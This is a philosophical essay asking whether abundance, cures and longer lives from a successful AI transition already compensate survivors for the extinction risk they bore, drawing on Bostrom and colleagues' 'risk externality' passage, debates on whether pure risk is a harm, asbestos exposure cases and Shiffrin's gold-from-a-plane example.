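# Whether the benefits of a successful AI transition already compensate the people who survive it

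## The claim to a share of space and the reply that survivors are already paid

The *AI transition* is the period in which developers build AI systems far more capable than humans and those systems come to shape the world. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume, without arguing for it, that this will happen, and ask what good policy would then look like. In their scenario, cheap machines could do almost all human work, including scientific research, and early versions might quickly build better ones. Economic growth could speed up by several orders of magnitude. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also expects cures for all diseases and therapies that restore youth to the old and sick. In his simplest model, a person's remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to about 1,400.

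The same systems might also kill everyone. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the risk of AI causing destruction, up to and including human extinction, would not be very small. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think extinction is almost certain. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, warns that a rush to superintelligence would mean "slaughtering countless people who are alive today". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström will live to 65.

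A successful transition would also open up the *cosmic endowment*, the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. Bostrom and colleagues expect that, within some years of superintelligence, probes could travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and copy themselves from local materials on arrival. If no other civilisation is out there, the probes could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is between 125 million and 12.5 billion stars each.

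Nobody owns the resources of space yet. In *How to Make the Future Better*, the research group Forethought warns that a single country or company with a temporary technological lead could extend it by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. This risk is why people are interested in who should get what. A *cosmic share* is a portion of the resources of space assigned to a particular person, in addition to whatever that person gains from advanced AI in general. This assumes that human property rights outlast the transition, which *On owning galaxies* gives some reasons to doubt. The people with the most obvious case for a cosmic share are the *survivors*, those who were alive during the transition, ran the risk, and are still alive after it has gone well.

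### The girl in Azerbaijan

The clearest source for their case is a short passage on "risk externalities" in the paper by Bostrom and colleagues. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it, as a factory's smoke falls on the houses downwind. The extinction risk falls on everyone, including a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues use her as their example and argue that because she shares the risk, fairness requires that she also receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well". They extend this to everyone the project puts at risk, which means at least every human alive at the time.

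O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about money in *The Windfall Clause*. They propose that AI firms promise, well in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits, and one of their reasons is that humanity at large "will have borne the risk" of the innovations that produced them.

The *risk-bearing claim* applies this thought to space. It holds that people are owed a cosmic share because the transition exposed them to a risk of extinction. Bostrom and colleagues do not make this claim, and their own wording is looser and shifts. They say the girl should get a "commensurate" portion, but not whether it should match the risk she ran, which would make it compensation, or the size of the winnings, which would make it closer to a dividend. A few lines later they ask for "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing", which covers both. In their summary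 they ask only for "some share of the benefit, in compensation for the risk externality".

The passage also does not say that ordinary abundance would be too little. It does not mention the stars; the figures for the cosmic endowment are in a footnote three pages later, in a discussion of how rich the world might become. Defenders of the risk-bearing claim can fairly point out that the paper counts astronomical resources among the benefits of superintelligence, so a portion of "the benefits" might well include some of them. But a girl who receives a generous income, excellent medicine and several extra centuries of life has also received a portion of the benefits. The passage supports a claim to a cosmic share only if one adds the premise that these are not enough.

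Bostrom and colleagues also generalise the example into a *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom others' activities put at risk. The payment is for the "probabilistic harm", the chance of injury, whether or not an injury follows. Compensating for risk matters most where nobody could pay in full afterwards, because the victim is dead or the person responsible lacks the money or insurance, and extinction is an extreme case of this.

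The example does not fit the principle perfectly. The girl gets her portion only if things turn out well, and so only if she survives. If the problem is that nobody can compensate the dead, the natural remedy is an *advance payment*, which everyone exposed to the risk receives before anyone knows how it will turn out. A credible promise of later benefits partly does this, since the promise may be worth something to her now, but it gives her none of those benefits in the futures where she dies, which are the ones she most needed compensation for.

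In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues warn that the principle, applied carelessly, could stop risks that society should want people to take, including many kinds of experiment and innovation. Suppose an inventor stands to earn 5 from a project that would impose an expected cost of 10 on strangers and bring them benefits worth 30. The project would produce a net gain of 25. But if the inventor is charged for the 10 and not credited for the 30, he loses 5 by going ahead, so he gives up the project. With no charge or credit, he would have gone ahead. Bostrom and colleagues therefore say that making people answer for the harms they spread, while ignoring the benefits they spread, can give worse incentives than doing neither.

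This footnote is the closest the passage comes to the idea that survivors have already been compensated, because it counts the good effects of a risky venture together with the bad ones. But it is about what inventors will do. An inventor might deserve credit in a calculation about incentives and still owe something to a particular person who bore the risk without agreeing to it.

### Full compensation, baselines and offsets

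The claim that someone has already been compensated is a claim about amounts, and a few terms from the theory of compensation distinguish those amounts.

*Full compensation* is the payment that leaves a person as well off, by their own judgment, as if the loss or exposure had not occurred. If a thief takes a bicycle that would sell for £200 second-hand, £200 would fully compensate most owners, but it may fall well short for an owner whose late father taught her to ride on it.

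Whether someone has lost depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which one compares their actual situation. A worker whose pay rises by 2 per cent while prices rise by 4 has gained if the baseline is last year's pay, but lost if it is what that pay could buy. Bostrom insists that the alternative to superintelligence is not a "risk-free baseline", because some 170,000 people already die every day. Compared with that world, a survivor with a rejuvenated body has gained enormously. A critic might instead compare the survivor with someone in a world where developers took longer and ran a smaller risk to reach the same medicine, which would make the gain look much smaller.

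An *offset* is the deduction of a benefit from the compensation owed for a loss. For example, a neighbour's tree falls through a shed roof and does £500 of damage, and the shed's owner sells the timber for £80. If the neighbour then pays the owner £420, he has offset the £80. People may disagree about whether that is reasonable, and courts have developed rules about such deductions.

People can also judge a risk *ex ante*, before they know its outcome, or *ex post*, when they know it. A year's fire insurance on a house that did not burn down was a sensible purchase ex ante, even though it looks like wasted money ex post. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which in 2005 granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stock options (rights to buy its shares later at a fixed price). Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year. By 2013 he had made more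 than $5.3 billion from the options before tax. The award was wildly excessive pay ex post but acceptable ex ante, and O'Keefe and colleagues hold that ex ante is the proper way to judge it.

The two viewpoints differ just as sharply for the survivors of an AI transition. Ex post, nothing happened to them, although ex ante they stood some chance of losing everything.

### The reply in five premises

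The *already-compensated reply* is that abundance, cures and longer lives have already paid survivors for the exposure, so that a cosmic share would pay them twice. A limited search of the literature found no author who says this outright. What follows is a reconstruction, pieced together from neighbouring views:

1. The risk-bearing claim is a claim for compensation, so the size of the loss limits what survivors can ask for.
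2. Survivors receive abundance, cures and longer lives.
3. These benefits count as compensation for the exposure.
4. They are worth at least as much to survivors as the exposure cost them.
5. Paying again for the same loss counts it twice.

If all five hold, survivors have no further claim based on having run the risk. Other grounds for claiming a share of space, such as equality, would be unaffected.

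A smaller case shows how the premises depend on one another. A man takes his neighbour's £20,000 car without asking and drives it over an icy pass to a casino, with a one-in-ten chance of wrecking it. He returns the car undamaged, having won £1 million, and gives her £5,000. A tenth of £20,000 is £2,000, so the £5,000 seems to more than cover the risk to her car, and asking for more on the same ground looks greedy. She might reply that she wants a share of the winnings because her car got him there, not payment for the risk. That reply rejects premise 1. Or she might discover that he gave £5,000 to every household in the street, including people whose cars he never touched. It would then be hard to see her £5,000 as payment for anything, which casts doubt on premise 3. Children born after a successful AI transition would be like those other households, since they would share the same abundance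 without having faced the risk.

Premise 1 can be challenged in two ways. One could question whether survivors lost anything, given that the catastrophe never came, which the next section discusses. One could also argue, like the owner of the car, that survivors have a *fair-share claim*, meaning a claim to a just part of a venture's gains, which may exceed full compensation. The phrase "compensation or benefit-sharing" allows for such a claim, and the section before the conclusion evaluates it along with proposals to divide up the galaxies.

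Premise 2 depends on somebody choosing to share. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of it would give every human $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare and much else. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is roughly six doublings. *The Windfall Clause* proposes a formula under which a firm that made $5 trillion in 2060, a little under 2 per cent of world output, would give away about $488 billion, or around $50 for each of ten billion people. The two figures do not conflict, since the second comes from one firm in a much poorer world, but they show how wide a range of outcomes "survivors receive abundance" covers. The section on the size of the benefits discusses who would receive them.

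Premise 3 concerns what survivors' benefits are for, rather than how large they are. Bostrom and colleagues list two separate aims for policy. "Universal benefit" is the share that everyone should get as compensation for the risk. "Epsilon-magnanimity" is the small generosity that becomes almost free when the world is rich enough, and it may include a basic income for everyone. They do not say whether the same income could meet both aims. If it could, the reply that survivors are already paid is well supported. If the income is a kindness that a rich world would owe or offer anyway, survivors are still owed compensation for the risk.

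Bostrom's later paper compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. A patient who survives such an operation does not normally ask the surgeon for compensation for the risk, but the patient agreed to take it, whereas the girl in Azerbaijan never agreed to the risk from AI. Two later sections discuss what follows from her lack of consent, one on whether an unrequested benefit can settle a debt and the other on which benefits the law deducts from compensation.

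The writers who come closest to premise 4 are arguing about inequality. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, attacks the epilogue to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. According to the post, the epilogue treats a permanent underclass as tolerable so long as its members are rich by the standards of 2026. The post objects that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and that this energy can ultimately provide more years of life, which don't lose their value the way extra rooms in a mansion do. By contrast, a participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* expects the universe to be so abundant that their own selfish desires would "get saturated almost immediately". *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral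 Codex Ten, allows that even the poor might live like kings but still finds something "weird and bad" in a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmic endowment.

These disagreements affect how much a cosmic share would be worth to its recipient, but they do much less to settle premise 4. A survivor who lives ten thousand years while a richer one lives ten million may have a serious complaint about equality, yet the ten thousand years might still compensate many times over for the risk that survivor faced. Whether they do depends on how large the benefits are relative to the risk, for the old as well as the young, and on whether good years later can compensate for an earlier risk of death. Separate sections discuss these two questions.

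Premise 5 is hard to deny once the others are accepted, since nobody thinks the owner of the shed should collect £500 twice. The difficulty is showing that the second payment is for the same loss, which the section on what the law deducts also discusses. Even if all five premises held, the reply would apply only to survivors. Had the transition gone badly, the girl in Azerbaijan would have died before anyone could pay her. The section on the victims of a catastrophe discusses what, if anything, anyone could have done for her beforehand.

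## What survivors lost if the catastrophe never happened

Compensation makes up for a loss, so people who ask for it have to say what they lost. Survivors of a successful AI transition would find this hard, because they would be alive, healthy and rich. Bostrom and colleagues count the risk itself as a harm. Philosophers of law disagree about whether risk is a harm, and much of their debate relies on examples about guns.

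### The sleeper and the bullet

Suppose a stranger fires a rifle through an open window into a room where a woman is asleep. He does it for the thrill, with a one-in-six chance of killing her. The bullet passes over the bed and out another window. The stranger never does it again, and the woman never finds out. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) uses a similar case, in which a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate and the gun does not fire. Philosophers call this *pure risk*, meaning that the harm does not happen and the person at risk knows nothing about it.

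One thing the sleeper might have lost is life expectancy. If she had 40 years left, her expected remaining life fell by a sixth, to about 33 years, while the bullet was in the air, and returned to 40 a moment later.

Another candidate is fear, along with any plans she gave up because of the danger. The sleeper felt no fear and gave up nothing. Bowen points out that if the housemate in his example confessed the next morning, the victim might buy a lock, stay with friends or move out. Those would be real harms, but they would come from learning about the risk. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of an article by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, calls them second-order effects and explains that they cannot show what is wrong with the risk itself.

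The sleeper also seems to have had a right that strangers not shoot into her bedroom, and the stranger infringed it. Finally, nobody asked her. Her consent would have answered both complaints, but when one decision affects many people, a person can have the first complaint without the second. If a town votes to let a factory store explosives near its houses, a resident who voted no has had a say but has not consented.

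Unlike the sleeper, many survivors of an AI transition would have known about the danger. Häggström, a Swedish professor who doubts in print whether he will live to 65, could claim compensation for years of worry, but the girl in Azerbaijan, whose case started the argument, could not. If she lost anything, it must be something that the sleeper lost too.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein argues that a risk can harm someone even if nothing comes of it. Rowe reports her view in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021): people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and leaves them worse off. Part of her argument is that people prefer not to face a chance of injury, and thwarting people's preferences makes their lives go worse. On this view, a stranger who shoots at a sleeping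 woman and misses has harmed her, even if she never finds out, because she would have preferred that nobody shoot at her.

Bowen's main objection is that people want safety for the sake of something else. He borrows an example in which Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. In the same way, the sleeper wanted to be safe so that she would not get hurt. The stranger frustrated her wish for safety, but she did not get hurt, so she still got everything she wanted safety for.

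Bowen then imagines someone who would receive so much compensation for an injury that she does not care whether she suffers it. He thinks it would be very odd if she still minded the risk of that injury, provided the compensation also covered her anxiety. The example does not fully carry over to extinction, since no payment could make a dead person indifferent to having died. But it does suggest that people mind a risk of death because they mind dying. Bowen allows that a few people may value safety for its own sake, and that a risk might harm them. Yet what the stranger did seems just as serious when his target wants safety only to avoid harm.

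Counting risks as harms also seems to give the wrong totals. Suppose two people get the same electric shock, which harms each of them by 100 units. One had faced a 50 per cent chance of it and the other a 25 per cent chance. If the risks were harms too, worth 50 and 25, the totals would be 150 and 125, although the two people seem equally badly off. Finkelstein replies that when the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. Bowen answers that the same shock would then have made the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. He also sees no good reason why the harm of the risk should disappear when the injury occurs. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, still defends an account based on people's desires, while describing it as widely unpopular.

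Bowen sets out a dilemma that Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, and other writers use against that account. If a person's good depends on what she actually wants, risk is not harmful as such, because, as Perry observes, people can want almost anything and some will prefer a risky situation to a safe one. If her good depends instead on what she would want knowing all the facts, she would know that the bullet was going to miss and would have no reason to mind the risk.

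*Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry 2003) argues that to harm someone is to leave one of their interests in a worse state than before. The sleeper wakes up as healthy as she went to bed, so Perry's general account also implies that the stranger did not harm her. The rival test, which compares her with how she would have been if the stranger had stayed at home, gives the same result. Both tests are comparative. The next section discusses Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative account of harm.

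Bowen agrees with Perry that risk is not a harm but thinks the dilemma fails, because a person can know everything relevant before a decision without knowing how it will turn out. Someone who knew the wind, the rifle and the stranger's aim, but not where this bullet would go, would still want the stranger to put the gun down. The risk disappears only if one judges after the outcome is known, and the two sides disagree about whether to judge that way.

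Oberdiek also criticizes the appeal to preferences but agrees with Finkelstein that risk can harm. On his view, which Bowen and Rowe both describe, people need a range of safe and worthwhile options to run their own lives. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there, even from a person who never goes that way. Exposing people to other risks also takes away options, though less visibly.

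It is hard to say which option the sleeper lost. She was not choosing anything at the time, and in the morning she could do everything she could have done the night before. The stranger could have taken away all her future choices, but as Bowen points out, that means only that he risked taking them away. Oberdiek's account also strangely implies that a risk cannot by itself harm a baby, because a baby has no plans for the risk to disrupt.

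Oberdiek's account fits an AI transition better than it fits the bullet. The transition would last for years, while people were choosing careers and deciding whether to have children, and nobody could avoid the danger by moving house, so it would be like a trap on every path. But a danger that is equally bad everywhere gives people no reason to choose one option over another. It would most affect options whose benefits come late, such as a long training or saving for old age. Oberdiek could count these as less valuable even for someone who never noticed the danger. In that case, the girl in Azerbaijan would have suffered a loss of her own if she was old enough to be making plans.

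Rowe thinks all of these accounts fail. People mean two things by "risk", and he thinks neither can damage anyone's interests. One is a person's degree of belief. In his example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger. She believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The one-in-six risk is only Beth's belief, which cannot damage Adam's interests.

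The other kind of risk is a fact about the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. Rowe imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that will shoot Adam if number 13 comes up, and a perfect predictor who foresees that the number won't come up. A sensible guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe argues that if the risk itself were harmful, the guardian ought to be willing to pay something.

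Stefánsson offers the main reply in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. He takes an objective probability to be the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts. Those facts determine the probability much as they determine the temperature, and a dangerous temperature can matter to a runner who has not looked at the thermometer. If a perfect prediction is possible, then the best judgement is that number 13 has no chance, and Adam faces no risk. The example therefore cannot show that genuine risks are harmless.

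This helps survivors less than it might seem to. Much of the uncertainty about advanced AI concerns how a particular system would behave once someone had built it, which is more like not knowing whether a gun is loaded than like waiting for a ball to drop. If the best possible judgement would have been that the system was safe, then on Stefánsson's account survivors faced no objective risk, however worried the experts were. Finkelstein's account runs into a different problem, because she understands objective risk as a frequency. A one-in-ten risk of a heart attack means that a tenth of relevantly similar people have one. Humanity will have no set of similar AI transitions to count. (Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a risk in this frequency sense should be neither a tort, meaning a civil wrong, nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.)

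Stefánsson also has to say which interest the risk sets back, and he suggests an interest in safety. This raises the same problem as the case of Dan and the snow. Unless safety has value for the sleeper beyond the injuries it prevents, Stefánsson has shown that her risk was real but not that she lost anything because of it. Bowen's objection is the hardest of these to answer, and it makes lowered life expectancy a weak candidate for something survivors lost once the danger has passed.

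### A wrong without a loss

None of this makes the stranger's behaviour acceptable. Rowe thinks people who impose risks can wrong others without harming them, although the wrong is smaller if the risk is not a harm. Can someone who was wronged but not harmed claim compensation?

Many rights theorists hold that anyone who infringes a right must compensate the victim for the resulting losses. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) illustrates this with a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into an empty cabin. She was entitled to save her life, but it seems she should pay for the broken window. The stranger with the rifle behaved far worse than the hiker, but if he caused the sleeper no loss, he owes her nothing under this rule.

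Spafford rejects the rule because he thinks it treats blameless people unfairly. In one of his cases, a computer glitch emails someone permission to do something costly to the apparent sender. He thinks the person who trusted the email shouldn't have to bear the whole cost. AI developers who had publicly discussed the danger of extinction would have trouble claiming to be blameless in the same way.

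The philosopher David McCarthy's view is more favourable to survivors. He suggests that people can be liable for imposing a risk, whether or not it leads to harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend him against objections derived from Perry and Arthur Ripstein. Perry himself leaves some room for compensation without harm, because he thinks compensation generally repairs a setback to someone's interests, and not every setback is a harm. Survivors might therefore have a claim even if being put at risk is not itself a harm, but they would have to identify an interest that the transition set back.

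Adriana Placani, whose work Bowen and Rowe both discuss, suggests that the loss is one of dignity. Someone who deliberately puts another person at risk without her consent treats her life as something they may gamble with. Bowen objects that the gamble is disrespectful because people already have a duty not to endanger one another, so the disrespect cannot explain the duty. Rowe points out that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much when the gun holds a blank.

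Rowe's objection actually gives survivors a more secure complaint. Suppose the AI systems turned out never to have been capable of killing anyone. Developers who believed there was a serious chance of extinction and went ahead without asking would still have gambled with everyone else's lives. Survivors could object to that without proving that the danger was real, but they could not easily convert the complaint into dollars or stars.

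### Exposure without injury in court

Judges have had to decide what to do about people who lived through a danger unharmed, or unharmed so far. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Ronen Perry, 2023) notes that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, and it favors relaxing that requirement. Two asbestos cases show how strictly courts apply the requirement.

Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for Metro-North, a commuter railroad in New York. Between 1985 and 1988 he spent about an hour of each working day stripping asbestos insulation from pipes in the steam tunnels under Grand Central Terminal. He and his colleagues came out so white with dust that people called them the "snowmen of Grand Central". The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley had no symptoms, but one of his experts put his added risk of death at 1 to 5 per cent and another at 1 to 3 per cent.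 He sued under a federal law for injured railroad workers. He asked for damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of check-ups ($950 a year for 36 years), but not for the risk itself.

In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997, reproduced on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court held that Buckley could not recover for distress "unless, and until," he showed symptoms of a disease. It also refused him a lump sum for medical check-ups, but left open whether a more limited arrangement might be lawful. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that his distress claim failed but would have let him claim the cost of the check-ups.

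American courts sometimes compensate people for the fright of a near miss. The Court cited an older case in which a train narrowly missed the plaintiff. If the sleeper had woken as the bullet went past, she might have had a similar claim. But the Court limited such claims to threats of immediate physical injury, and dread of superintelligence looks more like dread of asbestos. The trial judge also doubted that Buckley was really distressed, since he kept smoking and stayed in the job when he could have transferred. A survivor who sought compensation for ten years of terror about AI, but paid into a pension throughout, might face similar doubts.

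Workers can recover damages for the same fear once they are ill. In the later case Norfolk & Western v. Ayers (reproduced by Chan Robles), the Supreme Court allowed railroad workers who already had asbestosis, a lung disease, to recover damages for their fear of developing cancer.

The British claimants in Rothwell v. Chemical and Insulating Co (2007) had slightly more to show than Buckley. Their employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos, and they had developed pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the membrane that covers the lungs. Plaques are a common sign of exposure but do not normally cause symptoms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, which covers the same litigation under another name. Law Gazette's *Damages for pleural plaques* reports that the judge at the first trial held that plaques alone were not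 an injury, but allowed the claims because he counted the plaques together with the risk of later disease and the anxiety about it.

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, unanimously rejected that approach. Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques* reports that the court did not count symptomless plaques, the risk of illness, or anxiety about it as damage. In *Johnston v NEI* (2007), a summary written the same day, the legal scholar Robert Stevens explained that claimants also could not create a valid claim by combining things that were not actionable on their own. He called the decision "wholly unsurprising", but found it depressing that the claimants would have had a good claim on another basis. One claimant had developed a psychiatric illness, which does count as an injury, but he lost because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

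Lady Justice Smith had argued in the Court of Appeal that the plaques were an injury. Law Gazette's *Issue of principle* reports that she considered the added risk of mesothelioma, a painful and fatal disease, very substantial, at usually 1 to 5 per cent, or 100 to 500 times the normal risk. The House of Lords ruling reversed what Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords* calls the settled practice of 20 years. Legislators in Scotland and Northern Ireland later changed the law to let people with plaques claim. Those laws would not help someone who had breathed in the same dust and faced the same risk but had not developed plaques. AI survivors would be in that person's position, with no physical sign of the risk they had faced.

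Their case would also be weaker than Buckley's because their danger is over. When Buckley sued, he might still have got cancer. The survivors are most like an asbestos worker who has died at 95 with clear lungs.

These cases do not settle whether exposure is a loss. Much of the reasoning in Buckley was practical. The Court worried that juries could not tell real distress from exaggeration, and cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. Paying everyone who was worried might leave less for those who later fell ill. In Britain, Stevens observed that Lord Hoffmann had assumed an increased risk of illness could be a compensable loss, and that he knew of no case that settled the point.

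Refusing to compensate people for exposure alone is also easier to defend when they can sue again if they fall ill, as Buckley could if he developed cancer. If courts waited for an injury before compensating anyone for a risk of extinction, nobody would ever be paid, because the survivors would have no injury and the victims could not sue. Anyone who cites these cases against the survivors' claim should acknowledge that the courts were not dealing with that kind of danger.

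### Which losses later prosperity could make good

If survivors lost nothing by being exposed to the risk, nobody owes them compensation for it, and the already-compensated reply is unnecessary. Opponents of the risk-bearing claim can still argue, as lawyers do, that no compensation was owed and that, if any was, survivors have already received it. But they should keep the two arguments separate. The reply becomes interesting only if survivors did lose something, and then it matters which loss the opponents have in mind.

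Lowered life expectancy is the easiest loss to make up for, because the benefits also include years of life. A one-in-six risk of death takes an expected six or seven years from someone with 40 left, and in Bostrom's simplest model survivors live centuries longer. Later sections cover whether years gained afterwards can count against an earlier risk of dying, and whether the gain outweighs the loss for everyone.

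Prosperity could repair some of the damage from fear and abandoned plans. Someone who gave up a medical degree because she expected the world to end could start again at 60 with a young body and free tuition. Prosperity would do less for a couple who decided against having children, if one of them died before the cures arrived. It couldn't undo years of dread, though a long and pleasant life afterwards might be ample compensation. Any such compensation should depend on how much people suffered, so giving everyone an equal share of cosmic resources would be a strange way to provide it.

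Wealth cannot give people a say in a decision that others have already made. It might buy their forgiveness, and many would probably choose a thousand healthy years over the vote they never had. A say in what happens next, including who gets to use the galaxies, would come closer to replacing what they lost. The girl in Azerbaijan would need a vote on how to divide up space, because receiving a piece of it would not give her that say.

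The infringed right is the hardest loss to make up for with prosperity. Suppose the stranger feels guilty and leaves £1 million in cash on the sleeper's doorstep without a note. She is now much better off than if he had never come near her house. If she later discovers what he did, she might decide that the money makes up for it, or she might want an apology and an explanation, and resent that he chose the price himself. The next section discusses whether a benefit she never requested could settle the matter without her agreement.

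## Whether a benefit nobody asked for can settle a debt

The guilty stranger meant his million pounds as payment, but abundance and cures would not be payment for anything, since developers would have built the machines for money or fame, or to help people. In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin published a thought experiment about a similar windfall, in which the same act causes both the gift and the injury.

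### Gold from a plane

Shiffrin imagines a man called Wealthy who lives on an island and wants to share his fortune with the people of the next island, who are comfortable but could use more money. A quarrel between the two governments prevents him from visiting, so he has gold cast into cubes worth $5 million each, flies over the other island and drops them near passers-by. He tries not to hit anyone but knows he might. Most of the islanders are delighted. One cube hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. If it had missed him, it would have landed at someone else's feet, so he could not have had the gold without the injury. Unlucky admits he has come out ahead, but he is not sure he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy had asked him.

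Shiffrin thinks Wealthy has wronged Unlucky, who can keep the gold and still claim damages for the broken arm. A drowning swimmer whose arm breaks as a rescuer drags her out is also better off overall, but hardly anyone thinks the rescuer owes her damages. According to Shiffrin, the difference is that the rescuer did a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, while Wealthy did harm to provide a *pure benefit*, a good that does not come from preventing or removing a harm. She thinks people may generally harm someone without asking to prevent a greater harm to them, but not to give them a pure benefit.

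MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, compare two reasons for burning a man's arm without his consent. Doing so seems permissible to keep his face from burning, but much less so to make him extremely handsome.

Shiffrin's account of harm differs from the comparative tests in the previous section, which put harm and benefit on a single scale. On that scale Unlucky ends up much better off, so nobody has harmed him overall. The philosopher Joel Feinberg takes this view of the rescued swimmer. Shiffrin instead treats harms as particular conditions, such as pain, injury and death, that put a person's circumstances sharply at odds with her will. Benefits are conditions of another kind, so the gold does not undo the harm of Unlucky's broken arm.

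She argues that a single scale cannot explain why people think hurting someone is so much worse than failing to improve their life. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, it can if a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. The argument that survivors are already compensated depends heavily on which view is right. If people count losses double, a large enough benefit will make up for most losses, and $5 million easily makes up for an injured arm. If harms and benefits belong on separate scales, giving more gold brings Wealthy no closer to making up for the injury.

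Shiffrin developed the principle to defend children who sue over being born with a painful condition, and she accepts that it extends to nearly all parents, since every life brings burdens that the child never agreed to. She thinks this helps to explain why parents must pay child support. But a reader may be surer that ordinary parents owe no damages for having children than of anything in the story about the gold, which would be a reason to doubt the principle. This objection also appears in the teaching notes.

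### A complaint without an unpaid loss

One can accept that Unlucky has a complaint but deny that he has an uncompensated loss. Suppose his treatment and lost wages come to $50,000, and he would want another $200,000 for the pain and shock. The gold already exceeds full compensation by $4.75 million. If he sues for the $250,000, it is hard to say what loss the money would make up for.

Shiffrin's defenders can answer that gifts do not pay debts. A man who owes his sister £500 and gives her a £2,000 necklace for her birthday still owes her £500, unless she agrees otherwise. But the sister lent a fixed sum, and her right to it doesn't depend on how well her life is going, whereas compensation is supposed to make up for leaving someone worse off. A closer case is a brother who drills through her wall without asking and finds £2,000 in old banknotes, which are hers to keep. Many people would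 still want him to pay for the plaster, but they could not say that she had lost money overall.

Unlucky's critics seem to be right that he suffered no overall loss, but only because he agrees that the gold outweighs the injury to his arm. A violinist whose arm never healed might disagree, and some philosophers think money and bodily injury cannot be compared at all.

Survivors of an AI transition are like the islanders who found $5 million in gold lying beside them, not like Unlucky, whose arm was broken. Shiffrin's case for damages depends on the broken arm, and survivors have no such injury. They can still appeal to the broader principle behind her argument, which "forbids the imposition of significant burdens and risks" on people who have not consented. According to the teaching notes, Wealthy might have killed someone, which would be bad behaviour even if every cube had missed. The unhurt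 islanders can criticise him for this and keep the gold, but they would struggle to justify a claim for damages.

### The passenger who missed the crash

The philosopher James Woodward describes a case in which an airline refuses to sell a Black man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him, and he would be right to be furious if its lawyers suggested that he ought to be grateful.

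Because of the crash, he can hardly claim the value of the flight he missed. He can still ask the airline to apologize, change its policy, and hold someone there accountable for what happened.

Opponents of the risk-bearing claim will say that the airline was merely lucky. Nobody there was trying to keep the man alive, and as far as anyone could tell, the refusal would only make his day worse. AI developers, by contrast, may foresee the cures and sincerely want them, which makes them more like Wealthy. This difference counts in their favour when people decide how much to blame them, but it does not remove the complaint. As *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) argues, a wrongdoer can discount someone's claims even if violating them is only a predictable side effect of what he is trying to do. Endangering the girl in Azerbaijan could be such a side effect.

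Woodward is also associated with a puzzle about people who owe their existence to the act they complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a small change in the timing of conception would very probably have produced a different child, which makes it hard to say that slavery, for example, left people born long afterwards worse off. The puzzle would not apply to most survivors, because they were alive before the transition began, but it would apply to a child conceived partway through. Had the AI industry moved more slowly, her parents would probably have had someone else, so she cannot say that a slower transition would have been better for her. She might still use the distinction McMahan draws in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* between an act that is worse for a child and one that is bad for her. The passenger needs neither claim, since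 he existed all along and can point to how the airline treated him.

### Rescue or windfall

Shiffrin's distinction gives the already-compensated reply some support. Death is a harm on her account, and ageing kills most people who live long enough, so someone who cures ageing is more like the rescuer than like Wealthy. Cures are probably also what most survivors would value most. If the exposure was a necessary part of the rescue, survivors might have no more claim to damages than the swimmer has.

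Abundance is harder to classify. For a Swedish professor with a pension, a tenfold rise in income is a pure benefit. For a family that gets its water from a dirty well, the first part of that rise removes a harm, and only the rest is a pure benefit. A galaxy would be a pure benefit to almost anyone, so by Shiffrin's rule a developer could not excuse exposing people to risk by saying he was trying to get everyone a galaxy.

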